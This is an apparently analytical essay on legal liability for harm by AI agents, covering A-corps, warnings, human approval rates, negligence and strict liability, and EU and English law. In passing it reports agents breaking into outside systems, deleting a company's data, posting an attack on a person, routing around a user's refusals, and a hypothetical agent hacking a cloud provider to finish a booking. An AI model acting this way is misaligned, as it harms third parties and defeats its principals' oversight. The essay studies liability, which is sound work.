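Later discoveries have weakened the theory. Hammurabi's laws, which archaeologists found twenty years after Holmes's lecture, are more than a thousand years older than the Twelve Tables, and they deal with goring oxen only by payments of money, without killing the ox or handing it over. Jacob Finkelstein, a historian of Mesopotamia, argued in *The Ox That Gored* (1981) that the Bible's stoning of the ox expressed a religious belief that people rank above animals. Alexander and colleagues mention that suits against things, such as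 ships, may originate in the deodand, but they regard the modern suit as a practical device for reaching an owner.

Limiting liability for an AI agent to a fixed fund can be useful even though there is no point in taking revenge on software. The principal knows the most she can lose, and the victim has something to claim against.

### Companies run by AI agents

The most developed proposal is in *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), which starts from the difficulty of working out which agent did what. In its example, a man agrees to let an AI model improve his internet connection. The model launches seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his house has been using a defence contractor's network, and by then some of the agents no longer exist.

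Their solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and a public register would name its owners. Each act on its behalf would need a digital signature, and whoever held the main key could give other agents narrower powers, such as permission to spend up to $100. The company could not disown anything done with its key, even if an agent had acted outside its assigned work.

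Arbel and colleagues would give the owners limited liability, so that they could lose what they had put into the company but not usually their houses and savings. This would give people an incentive to register. It would also avoid making a principal pay for something he could not practicably have prevented, which deters nothing and may be unfair. Arbel and colleagues compare an AI agent to a Wal-Mart employee who commits murder. Wal-Mart can seldom foresee the crime, so the law needs a way to deter the employee. An AI agent cannot go to prison, but it needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, so a company that lost its assets in court would be less able to pursue those goals.

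How much this argument protects a user like Mara depends on what she could have done beforehand. It is also only about deterrence, and her tenant would need the $30,000 even if the threat of having to pay it could not have changed anyone's behaviour.

Under the proposal, a court could still reach an owner's other assets if the owner had put too little money into the company, mixed its funds with his own or used it to hide a fraud. An owner who ordered the harm or carelessly created a harmful system would also be liable. But courts are cautious about holding owners liable for underfunding a company. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York man had divided his taxi business into ten companies, each with two cabs and the legally required $10,000 of insurance per cab. One of the cabs severely injured a pedestrian. The state's highest court held that the companies' thin assets were not enough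 to make the owner pay, and that the legislature should raise the required insurance if it was too low.

So the amount an A-corp must hold matters as much as who owns it. Arbel and colleagues admit that market pressure would not protect strangers, who do not choose which agent injures them. This is one of their reasons for eventually making registration compulsory. Protecting strangers would also require a compulsory minimum of capital or insurance for each A-corp.

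### Animals and agents without an owner

All of these schemes assume an owner. But according to *Mishnayos Bava Kamma Perek 4 Mishnah 7*, an ox that kills a person must die even if it belongs to nobody, like a wild ox in the desert or the ox of a convert who died without heirs. Rabbi Judah disagreed because such oxen have no owners. Bartenura, a fifteenth-century commentator, explains that Judah would have spared the convert's ox even if it had killed someone before the convert died, but that the law does not follow Judah.

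The majority's rule stops the ox from killing again but compensates no one. The same rule would be a sensible minimum for AI agents, since whoever supplies an agent's computing power can switch it off without knowing whose agent it is.

In Roman law, an animal could easily become ownerless. The *Digest* discusses a bear that escapes and then hurts someone. The victim could not sue the former owner, whose ownership ended when the bear got away. A separate edict, however, made people liable for keeping bears, lions and similar animals where the public passed by. England's Animals Act deals more neatly with animals that no longer have an owner or possessor, because the last keeper remains the keeper until somebody else takes over. The same rule would suit a person who deliberately releases an AI agent, provided the victim can identify that person.

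In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen and Sonia Farrell Pearson discuss agents whose actions nobody can usefully trace to a legally accountable person or institution. The creator may have died or may live in a country whose courts will not help, the nominal owner may be a shell company, or the chain of subagents may be too long to follow. The paper asks whether the law should require such agents to hold assets, but as a thought experiment rather than a recommendation.

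The best argument for giving AI agents their own funds is that victims would have something to collect, as they did from a ship whose owner was abroad or unknown. An agent that cared about money might also take fewer risks, and might behave honestly to keep a reputation that helped it earn more. Cowen and Pearson think this could work on agents that are already mostly well behaved, but doubt it would restrain a malicious one, which could hide its money or pay a person to open accounts for it.

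Even a cooperative agent might hold too little money to pay for the harm it does. Drivers solve that problem with insurance, but insurers base premiums partly on past accidents, and an agent might be able to escape its record by abandoning its registered identity after an accident. Liability for harm done by a Roman ox followed the ox to its next owner, whereas an AI agent can move on and leave its liability with a company that has no assets. Money also cannot undo some harms, such as publishing a client's psychiatric records.

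### Must a human stay answerable?

Argentina's government wants to go further than Arbel and colleagues. In May 2026 it sent Congress a bill to allow companies run by AI agents or robots, with or without human shareholders. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that an AI has no body to imprison. President Javier Milei replied in *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Oficina del Presidente, 2026) that if AI-run firms are riskier, there is more reason to tie identifiable assets to them, and that he would rather have a claim against a company's net worth than no protection.

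His bill relies on humans more than this exchange suggests. Even the most autonomous kind of company would need a human representative to sign certain acts and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). In August, Ybarra (2026) reported in *Senado* that a Senate committee had resumed debate on the bill.

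Shruti Rajagopalan of George Mason University's Mercatus Center thinks legal personhood is the wrong way to make AI agents accountable, according to the summary of her paper reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*. Corporations, Hindu idols, Islamic charitable trusts and rivers have all had legal personality, but always with human officeholders whom a court could question, prosecute or replace. An AI agent that nobody is responsible for has no such officeholder, and declaring it a legal person would not give it assets or a representative, or provide any way to shut it down. She would instead borrow from the rules for ships, aircraft and driverless cars. Agents would have to be registered and traceable, someone would have to show that they could pay for any harm the agents did, and the authorities could suspend the agents.

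Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, worry that relying too heavily on the idea that software acts as a human's agent will lead courts to grant software personhood. They see Air Canada's failed argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity as a predictable step in that direction. They want the companies behind AI agents to remain responsible for them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that courts enforce duties by threatening things people care about, but AI systems have no bodies or feelings to threaten.

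Some American states have already ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, and a Utah law of 2024 forbids public bodies to grant or recognise it. These laws would probably not stop an A-corp, because the legal person would be a company with human owners. They might be more of an obstacle to a company with no human members, which the law professor Shawn Bayern has argued, controversially, is possible under existing American law.

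Rajagopalan therefore disagrees with Arbel and colleagues less than the dispute over personhood suggests, since both want a register that traces each agent to a human. The difference that matters to a victim is how much that human has to pay. Rajagopalan wants financial backing in proportion to what the agent is allowed to do, whereas an A-corp's owner could risk only a small stake unless the law set a minimum.

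### Mara's agent with $10,000

Suppose Mara's agent runs the building through an A-corp that holds $10,000, and the A-corp is liable for both the flood and the deleted records. The losses total $70,000, so $60,000 of the tenant's and the firm's losses would go uncompensated.

| Arrangement | Tenant (lost $30,000) | Firm (lost $40,000) | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| They share the fund in proportion to their losses | $4,286 | $5,714 | $60,000 |
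| The tenant collects first | $10,000 | Nothing | $60,000 |
| Mara knew about the valve and loses the limit for the flood | $30,000 | Up to $10,000 | At least $30,000 |
| The company has $100,000 of insurance that covers both losses | $30,000 | $40,000 | Nothing |

Mara's victims may not recover even the $10,000, because the agent keeps working while she is unconscious and may have spent the money on heating oil and refunds by the ninth day. They would then have nothing to collect, like people with a claim against a ship that has sunk.

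The third row applies the shipowner's rule to the variant in which Mara had seen the agent open a valve wrongly a month earlier. She should pay for the flood in full, because she left a known fault uncorrected, like a shipowner who sends out a ship he knows is defective. The Roman rule for slaves might be more lenient, because she could not have stopped the agent on day three.

The amount available to victims also depends on what counts as the thing that did the harm. The juries Blackstone described could forfeit a whole cart or only its wheel. If the law limits Mara's liability to the agent's account, her victims bear most of the loss. If it treats the agent and the building it was running as one thing, as it would treat a ship and its steering gear, the limit is the building's value, which would almost certainly cover the whole $70,000.

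## Whether the principal could have known or prevented anything beforehand

A cap on liability limits how much Mara can lose. Under most of the other rules, whether she pays at all depends on what she did while she was well, given what she knew about her agent and which precautions she could have taken. Choosing between the rules also requires knowing whether the threat of liability would have changed her behaviour.

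### Warnings about a model, a version and a copy

A warning about an ox concerns one animal, but an AI model runs as thousands of copies at once. Its developer regularly replaces the model, and each copy's behaviour depends partly on its instructions and on what it is connected to.

Suppose a landlord in another city used the same version of the same product as Mara, and last month his agent wrongly opened a valve and caused a flood. The two agents are much more alike than two oxen from one herd, so his flood is good evidence that her agent could make the same mistake. It would make little sense to treat Mara as unwarned because her own copy had a clean record. A report that the same model had deleted a database in a coding tool would be much weaker evidence about how her agent handles valves. A sensible rule would probably count a warning if it concerned a similar product with similar access.

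The PocketOS case shows why the product matters as well as the model. The earlier accidents that Crane listed involved Cursor, which lets users choose among several companies' models, so some may have happened with a different model from the one that deleted his data. They would still be relevant warnings if the cause was the way Cursor controls what an agent may do.

Updates are harder, because an update can cure a fault, leave it in place or add a new one, and a landlord cannot tell which. If every update cancelled earlier warnings, users would rarely be on notice. So Rabbi Yose's view that a warning outlasts a change of custody suits software better than Rabbi Meir's. The exception should be when the supplier says it has fixed the particular fault. Mara could rely on that much as Jenner, the driver with epilepsy, relied on his doctor.

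Published test results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the company's coding agent with OpenAI's, but notes in a footnote that OpenAI had released a new version of the tested feature a week earlier.

That August announcement was about an update that changed how closely people supervise their agents. Claude Code used to ask its user to approve actions such as running a command. Since 14 August, new sessions on several plans have used an automated check instead, unless the user had already chosen another setting. Someone who set up the agent in July, expecting it to ask first, might not have realised in September that it had mostly stopped asking. But Anthropic put a notice in the product, and a court would probably expect users to have read it.

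### Do published accidents count as notice?

Developers publish a good deal about what goes wrong. They usually release a major new model with a system card, which describes its abilities, test results and any misbehaviour that testers saw. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, and Nguyen and colleagues note that Anthropic's agents also broke into outside organisations' systems in 2026.

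Mara has probably read none of this. Even if the law held her to what she should have known, and not only to what she had reason to know, a court would be unlikely to expect a landlord to study a system card. A company that sells the agent to thousands of landlords has staff who can read one, so it is fair to treat the company as warned.

*How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that developers should tell users about a system's limits, and that the more able users are to make an informed decision, the more accountable they should be. A doctor who knows a diagnostic tool's error rate and relies on it anyway should share the blame for a wrong diagnosis. Herbosch also doubts that a warning can fully convey the risks of a complex system. One sentence on the set-up screen advising Mara to fit a flow limit would warn her better than a hundred technical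 pages.

A warning can also be too broad to shift liability. If "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a screen were enough, suppliers could pass every loss to their users. In its announcement, Anthropic more usefully advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A company that read this and still let the agent change its live database without review would have trouble arguing that it could not have foreseen the damage.

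Notice of a risk may not make people more careful. In August and September, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of those who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of agent action without looking closely, compared with 43% of those who had heard of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

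This doesn't show that reading about accidents makes people careless, since bold users may simply hear more news and the sample wasn't representative. But it doesn't support the hope that publishing incidents will make users watch their agents. So a published warning may make it fair to hold a user liable for a loss without making the loss any less likely.

### Making foreseeability easier to prove

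In negligence, the victim must show that the harm was foreseeable, but AI agents sometimes fail in ways nobody has seen before. *Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, calls this the "foreseeability gap". It proposes basing liability on the reason for the failure, which would require developers to track where each part of their workflow came from.

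Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, thinks existing law is adequate if courts describe the danger broadly enough. She divides AI risks into misuse, malfunction and alignment failures, in which the system pursues goals other than the ones people gave it. She sees little difficulty with misuse and malfunction. Alignment failures are foreseeable as a type, since experts warn about them constantly, but almost nobody can predict a particular one. She would have courts ask only whether the general type of risk was foreseeable. Otherwise, she argues, companies and users could use the alignment problem to escape liability altogether.

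It is difficult to decide how specifically a harm must be foreseeable, since any harm is foreseeable if it is described generally enough. Lior's own illustration is a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips destroys the world. If that is a foreseeable result of releasing AI, it is hard to think of anything that isn't. In *Brant v. Shaw*, the Washington court refused to hold a driver liable merely because a collision fell within a general field of danger. For Mara's case, "agents that control valves sometimes leave them open" would be a reasonable level of detail. It does not require her to foresee the exact error, and it does not make her answer for a libel.

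Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, proposes one change to the law. Before a jury considers whether a defendant was careless, a judge decides whether the defendant owed the victim a duty of care. In some states, such as New York, that decision can depend on the detailed facts, so a developer can end the case early by arguing that nobody could have foreseen the accident. Abungu wants courts in these states to treat as foreseeable any personal injury caused by the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an agent. One of his examples is an agent that causes a fire by switching on an electric stove while the resident is asleep.

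His reason is that developers choose to make their systems unpredictable. They could use simple decision trees, whose reasoning anyone can follow, but they prefer large neural networks because these are more accurate. Having made that choice, they shouldn't be able to plead unpredictability as a defence. But nobody can build a general-purpose agent out of decision trees, so the choice is whether to build one at all. That is like deciding to keep a tiger, and the argument may suit strict liability better than negligence.

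Keating and the lawyer Dilan Esper object that a duty to prevent harm nobody can foresee produces no extra care. Abungu replies that the jury would still consider foreseeability when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether the injury was too remote, and that getting injured people into court is worthwhile in itself.

None of this would help Mara's tenant, because the proposal covers personal injury and claims against developers, and he has a ruined flat and a claim against a user. If the agent had scalded him, he could rely on the proposal against the company that built the model.

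### How closely people watch their agents

It is uncertain whether Mara would have stopped the flood if she had been conscious. The best evidence on how people supervise agents comes from programmers, whose agents often pause to ask permission. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with the permission checks switched off.

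A high approval rate could just mean that most requests are harmless. To find out, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

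This may exaggerate the problem. The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic used the result to justify its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But the testers knew that someone was assessing them, which should have made them more careful.

People describe their own supervision more favorably, but their accounts are still not reassuring. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. About 40% let the agent run with little monitoring, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that checking everything defeats the purpose, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

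Being careful in general does not seem to help much. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the developers who carefully checked most or all of the code their agents wrote still often approved some type of action without close review. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems were less strict than the others about six of the seven types of action. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did. Users may also supervise less as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom.

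As Abungu notes, courts have held that an industry's usual practice can fall short of reasonable care. But these numbers matter more for causation than for fault. If Mara had been at her desk and as attentive as the paid testers, she would have approved the agent's request to open the valve about six times in seven. So a principal who clicks through hundreds of requests provides little more supervision than one in hospital, and Mara's coma matters less than it first appears. Because an approval button is a weak precaution, a deployer should not be able to escape liability just by showing that its agent asked for approval.

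### Limits that work without anyone watching

Limits that hold when nobody is paying attention are better, though people are not good at setting them either. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that the participants wrote in advance blocked fewer improper actions than approving each action or leaving the decision to an automated reviewer. Most of these rules required the agent to ask for approval. If the principal may be unreachable, such a rule is good only if the agent treats silence as a refusal.

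A spending cap is easy to set and protects well against an agent that buys too much. It would not have prevented Mara's flood or the deleted records, because neither involved spending. A cap on payments may also miss promises to pay. The agent that committed Sebastian Heyneman to a sponsorship in Davos had agreed to the price but not paid it, so the cap would have to apply to contracts too.

Time limits work best against harm that builds up slowly. The post attacking Scott Shambaugh appeared eight hours into a 59-hour run, so a six-hour limit would have prevented it, but a one-day limit would not. No practical time limit would have saved PocketOS's data, which was deleted in nine seconds.

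An automatic shutdown can be triggered by signs of trouble as well as by a time limit. Claude Code goes back to asking for approval if its automated check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. If nobody is there to approve, it in effect stops. The agent should not be able to bypass the trigger, however. Salerno and colleagues interviewed someone who had refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and found another way to continue. A physical limit on the valve is safer than an instruction, which the agent could reinterpret.

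A named substitute is as prone to inattention as everyone else, so he is more useful as a contact for victims than as an approver of the agent's actions. Mara could have asked a friend to be that contact with almost no effort, so it is hard to excuse her if she didn't.

### Would the threat of a bill have moved Mara?

Liability can serve to prevent harm as well as compensate for it. *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, a 1980 article by the economist Steven Shavell, compares how the two rules affect how carefully people do something and how much of it they do. Both rules can make people careful, but only strict liability makes them consider the harm that remains despite their care when they decide how much to do.

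Suppose the agent has a 2% chance of causing a $30,000 flood over one winter, so the expected damage is $600. A $50 flow limit cuts the chance to 0.5% and the expected damage to $150. The agent is worth $120 more to Mara than an ordinary thermostat.

| Mara's choice | Expected flood damage | Her gain under negligence | Her gain under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the agent without the limit | $600 | −$480 | −$480 |
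| Run the agent with the limit | $150 | $70 | −$80 |
| Switch the agent off | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Under the Learned Hand test, which Herbosch describes, a person is negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. The limit costs $50 and prevents $450 of expected damage, so Mara is negligent without it. If she fits it, she owes nothing for a flood and keeps $70 of the agent's value, while the tenant bears the remaining $150 of expected damage. Under strict liability she bears that $150 herself, so running the agent would lose her $80 and she switches it off. Switching it off is better overall, because the limit and the remaining damage together cost $200 and the agent is worth only $120.

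The rules lead to different outcomes only because the agent is worth between $50 and $200. If it were worth $300, Mara would run it with the limit under either rule. A court could in theory reach the same result under negligence by finding it careless to use the agent at all, but courts seldom consider whether an activity was worth doing.

Strict liability can also lead people to stop useful activities. If the agent saved the tenant $100 on his heating, its total value would be $220, more than the $200 it costs. Mara would still switch it off unless she could recover some of the saving through the rent. Herbosch raises a larger version of this problem, since early use of AI may improve later systems for people who never pay for that early use.

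The sum assumes that a court would hold Mara liable for any flood that happened without the limit. That seems right, because the limit prevents three floods in four and so would probably have prevented this one. Herbosch suggests that AI cases could borrow a rule from medical malpractice, under which the victim recovers his loss multiplied by the probability that carelessness caused it. The tenant would then get $22,500 instead of $30,000. If the missing precaution stopped only 30% of floods, he would get $9,000 under this rule and nothing under the ordinary standard of proof.

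A bigger assumption is that Mara knows the odds. If she thinks the chance of a flood is 0.1%, she expects the limit to save $22.50 and won't pay $50 for it under either rule. Liability would then compensate the tenant without influencing her, unless the prospect of paying had made her learn more about the risk. Her coma doesn't affect this, because she decides about the limit months earlier.

The threat of liability also weakens when the principal has too little money to pay for the harm, a problem Shavell later wrote about. The same numbers illustrate this effect.

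| The most Mara can lose | Under negligence | Under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | Runs it without the limit | Runs it without the limit |
| $3,000 | Runs it with the limit | Runs it without the limit |
| $10,000 | Runs it with the limit | Runs it with the limit |
| $30,000 or more | Runs it with the limit | Switches it off |

With $3,000 to lose, Mara buys the limit only under negligence. Without it, she has a 2% chance of losing everything, which is an expected loss of $60. The limit costs $50 and removes all of that loss under negligence, but under strict liability it removes only $45 and leaves her with $15. The row for $10,000 also applies to an owner who runs the agent through a company holding that amount. Strict liability then no longer leads the owner to switch the agent off, and the company's supporters should count this as a drawback of limiting her liability.

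Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive if the insurer charged about $600 without the limit and $150 with it. Lior expects premiums to encourage care in this way but adds that insurers need better data to price the risks accurately.

### What jurors do with blame for the software

Negligence gives Mara the right incentive only if juries can tell careful users from careless ones. A November 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues is the most direct test of how juries might treat harm by AI. The researchers registered their plan before collecting data. Each of the 199 mock jurors judged two of four invented cases, dividing the fault first with the AI system included and then without it. In a third round, a calculator showed them what their percentages meant in money.

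One of the cases resembles what happened to Mara's neighbour. A restaurant owner shares a server with an electronics shop. He gives an agent the password and asks it to fix his slow website. The agent finds the server full and deletes old data, most of which belongs to the shop, at a cost of $100,000. The shop's owner manages the server and has ignored two emails recommending backups.

Jurors put some of the fault on the software in 37% of the answers about this case, and in 25% of answers overall. When they could no longer blame the software, they moved some of its share to the user in 31 of the 97 answers that had blamed it, to the victim in 23, and to both in 17. In the other 26, the deployer took on roughly all of the software's share or more. Part of this shift is arithmetic, because removing one party raises everyone else's percentage. After the researchers adjusted for that, extra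 blame still fell on the user or the victim in 26 of 95 answers.

The jurors considered who could have prevented the harm. Between two parties, the one with more of a duty and an ability to prevent it received at least as much fault 84% of the time, compared with about 58% if the same shares had been assigned at random. In the server case, after the AI was removed, the shop's owner received an average of 41% of the fault. A firm that ignores advice about backups could therefore lose a large part of its claim, however badly someone else's agent behaved.

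Nguyen and colleagues propose that careless deployers and careless users of generative AI should be jointly and severally liable. They tested whether jurors would change their findings to trigger such rules and found that few did. When jurors had learned about a rule with a sharp threshold, 3.9% of their answers moved across it, compared with 2.3% in the control group. The proposal would not help when jurors shift blame only to the victim, as they did in 23 answers.

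These participants each read one paragraph and worked alone online, whereas real jurors hear evidence and argue with one another. All of the participants also had at least a bachelor's degree. If real juries behave similarly, though, Mara will bear some of the blame for her agent even if she is careful. Suppose juries held half of all careful landlords liable after a flood. Running the agent with the limit would then cost Mara another $75 in expected damages, leaving her $5 worse off than with a thermostat, so she would switch the agent off, as she would under strict liability.

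## Whether the maker, the deployer or the user counts as the keeper

Mara has been the obvious person to sue because the old cases start with an animal's owner. Unlike an ox, an AI agent usually has a company behind it that designed its behavior, sold the same agent to many customers and can change it remotely. Often there are two such companies, so Mara's tenant could sue the deployer that sold Mara the agent or the developer that built its model.

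The law doesn't have to choose only one of the maker, the deployer and the user as keeper. Under England's Animals Act, a keeper is anyone who owns an animal or has it in his possession, or who heads a household in which a child under sixteen does. A dog in kennels therefore has two keepers, its owner and the kennel operator, and a father can be the keeper of his young child's rabbit.

Official documents use different names for the parties. The company that deployed Mara's agent would be a "system provider" in Singapore's discussion paper and an "application developer" in the UK's legal statement. Singapore's "deployer" is a business that uses an agent for its own purposes, which describes Mara fairly well. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, counts anyone who uses a frontier model as a deployer. A law that makes "the deployer"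 liable could therefore apply to Mara or her supplier, depending on how it defines the term.

### What each of them could see and do on day three

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) asked more than twenty lawyers, academics and officials, including employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta, to study who should be responsible for AI agents. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (May 2026) starts from what each party controls. A developer chooses the model's training data and safeguards but doesn't know how people will use the model. The company that builds an agent on the model chooses the agent's tools, instructions and approval steps. The user sets the task, approves steps and monitors the agent.

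Applied to Mara's building during her coma, that gives roughly the following picture.

| Party | What it could see on day three | What it could change that day |
|---|---|---|
| Mara | Nothing | Nothing |
| Deployer | The agent's logs, if it keeps them, and any complaint from the tenant | This agent's permissions, or the whole account |
| Developer, running the model on its own servers | Requests to the model, unless it has promised not to keep them | The model itself, or the deployer's access to it |
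| Developer of a model that anyone can download | Nothing | Nothing |

A developer that hosts its model can monitor, update or stop it remotely, but cutting off the deployer in January would also stop the agents in thousands of other buildings. The deployer can stop Mara's agent alone. A developer may also fail to notice activity it is able to monitor. OpenAI took a week to recognise its own agents in the Hugging Face break-in.

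Updates make the makers' position even more unusual. Suppose the developer replaced the model on day two and the new version misread the building's sensors. Mara would then have lost control of an agent that differed somewhat from the one she had set up.

The working group's invented case also has an absent principal. Alice tells her agent to book a popular class that opens at midnight, and goes to bed. The document with her details is unavailable because the cloud company that stores it is doing maintenance, so the agent hacks the company's servers. The company loses money, and other customers' data leaks, leading to identity theft. The agent's recorded reasoning shows that it would normally have asked Alice, but she was asleep and the class might fill up.

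Alice had told the agent to ask before any high-impact action. Her supplier had warned her that agents sometimes do unexpected things, and its terms made her responsible for whatever the agent did. The browser tool had only carried out the clicks the agent chose. The cloud company's security met the industry standard. The group thought it possible that everyone had taken reasonable care and the harm happened anyway, and left open who should pay in that case.

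The group was also unsure whether the supplier owed the cloud company a duty of care at all, since such a duty might be owed to everyone. Hacking was also arguably too far removed from booking a class to be foreseeable. Some members replied that everybody knows agents behave unpredictably, so everyone who builds or uses one accepts that risk.

Most of the group thought that the common law could handle many of these cases, but that victims would struggle to prove them. They also considered strict liability shared among a defined set of companies, one of which would pay the victim and then recover from the others. Critics worried that users would stop being careful and that a company with good safeguards would pay as much as one with none. Possible compromises included capping liability or limiting it to victims within one or two steps of the defendant. The paper recommends no particular rule.

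### When the agent is a defective product

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm that a defect in its product causes, even if the manufacturer was careful. American lawyers usually distinguish three kinds of defect. A kettle whose handle falls off because a worker missed a screw has a manufacturing defect. If every kettle's handle falls off because the design has too few screws, and a safer design was reasonably available, the kettle has a design defect. If the kettle is safe only when half full and the manufacturer doesn't tell the buyer, it has a warning defect.

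An agent's mistakes are mostly design or warning defects, because every copy of the model is the same. Mara's tenant would argue that a safer design was available, such as a valve control that closes after ten minutes unless someone confirms it should stay open. In the United States, he might first have to persuade the court that software sold by subscription is a product.

The EU's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 covers software and AI systems whether or not they are part of a physical device, as the Solicitors Journal explains. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take into account any ability the product has to keep learning after release. The company that sells an AI agent under its own name counts as the manufacturer. The maker of a defective component, such as the model, is liable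 too, and the victim can collect the whole sum from either.

Manufacturers could traditionally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, so long as that was within the manufacturer's control. Unlike a kettle maker, a company that runs an agent on its own servers keeps control of it after the sale, and stays responsible for as long as that control lasts.

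The victim must still prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds evidence it had to disclose, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that the product is likely to be defective, or that the defect is likely to have caused the harm. A heating agent that opens a valve and leaves it open looks like an obvious malfunction.

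The directive has large gaps, however. Only individuals can claim, and only for personal injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of data they don't use for work. The directive would cover the tenant's ruined furniture but not the firm's booking records. A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country has abolished that defence. Free open-source software is exempt if its author supplies it outside any business, but a company that builds a commercial agent on it is still liable for the agent.

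Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies only to products that reach the market after that date. A directive does not by itself let one private party sue another, so victims in a country that misses the deadline will have to rely on older law until its legislature implements the directive.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for fault-based claims, which would have made it easier to prove that a careless company or user had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. EU law therefore helps a tenant who sues the maker, but a tenant who sues Mara can rely only on national negligence law.

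In England, strict product liability generally covers AI only inside a physical product, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*. If Mara's agent came built into a new boiler, the tenant might have a claim against the boiler's maker, but he probably wouldn't if she subscribed to the same agent and connected it herself. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing the status of software.

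### What English law would do without new legislation

On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and academics led by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement on harm by AI under English law. No court has to follow it, but judges have often cited the taskforce's earlier work on digital assets. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, deals only with harm that nobody intended.

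In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Whittaker summarises the conclusions of the drafters, whom he advised. They concluded that English law needs no special regime for AI. In their view, a careless user is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, as is the developer of a narrowly targeted application. The developer of a general-purpose model is usually not liable for uses that it could not foresee or that others had not tested enough. The drafters also ruled out vicarious liability for what an AI system does.

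This seems to favour the developer, but the drafters were stricter about agents that act on their own initiative. They thought it "highly likely" that a developer, a deployer or both would be liable unless such acts were unforeseeable, according to a passage quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, explains their comparison with a child. If an adult carelessly leaves a child with something dangerous, the child's own choice to use it usually does not excuse the adult.

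A supplier is usually not liable when a criminal chooses to misuse its product. The drafters compared AI companies with knife makers, who generally aren't liable for stabbings even though they know some customers will commit them. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes exceptions for AI that is obviously dangerous and for misuse that the company could and should have prevented. So under English law a supplier may have a better defence when a burglar uses its agent to flood a flat than when the agent floods it unprompted.

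On remote control, the statement also says that a court may be more likely to find that an application developer has taken on a duty to protect users from dangers if it has already sent out updates to deal with them. This seems to penalise responsible developers. A&O Shearman thinks the effect will be small, because a company that stopped sending updates would probably face more claims. The EU rule avoids this problem by making a manufacturer liable for a missing safety update whether or not it has sent one before.

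Mandagere explains that if the deployer should have logged what the agent received but failed to do so, a court can judge the tenant's evidence generously and the deployer's critically. But if nobody was careless, English law generally leaves the loss with the victim.

One passage may help the tenant against Mara even if she was careful. It concerns duties that people cannot pass to anyone else. For example, a hospital that uses a diagnostic tool can't tell an injured patient to sue the toolmaker. It has to pay the patient and then recover the money from the toolmaker if it can. Other examples in the passage include employers and people whose work endangers road users. The tenant could argue that a landlord who controls a tenant's heating belongs in the same group, but this would extend the law.

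### The driver who may look away and the driver who may not

Lawmakers and juries have already had to divide responsibility between a person who has stopped paying attention to the road and a company whose software is driving the car.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a person in the driving seat who switches on an authorised self-driving feature becomes a "user-in-charge" and generally cannot commit an offence through the way the car then drives. A company called the authorised self-driving entity, which may be the manufacturer, answers to the regulator for how the car behaves. The user must still insure the car and make sure that children wear seat belts.

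The car may ask the user to take back control, but it has to give him enough time and cope safely if he doesn't respond. His protection ends when that time runs out. The Act therefore makes the company responsible for preparing for the fact that some users won't respond.

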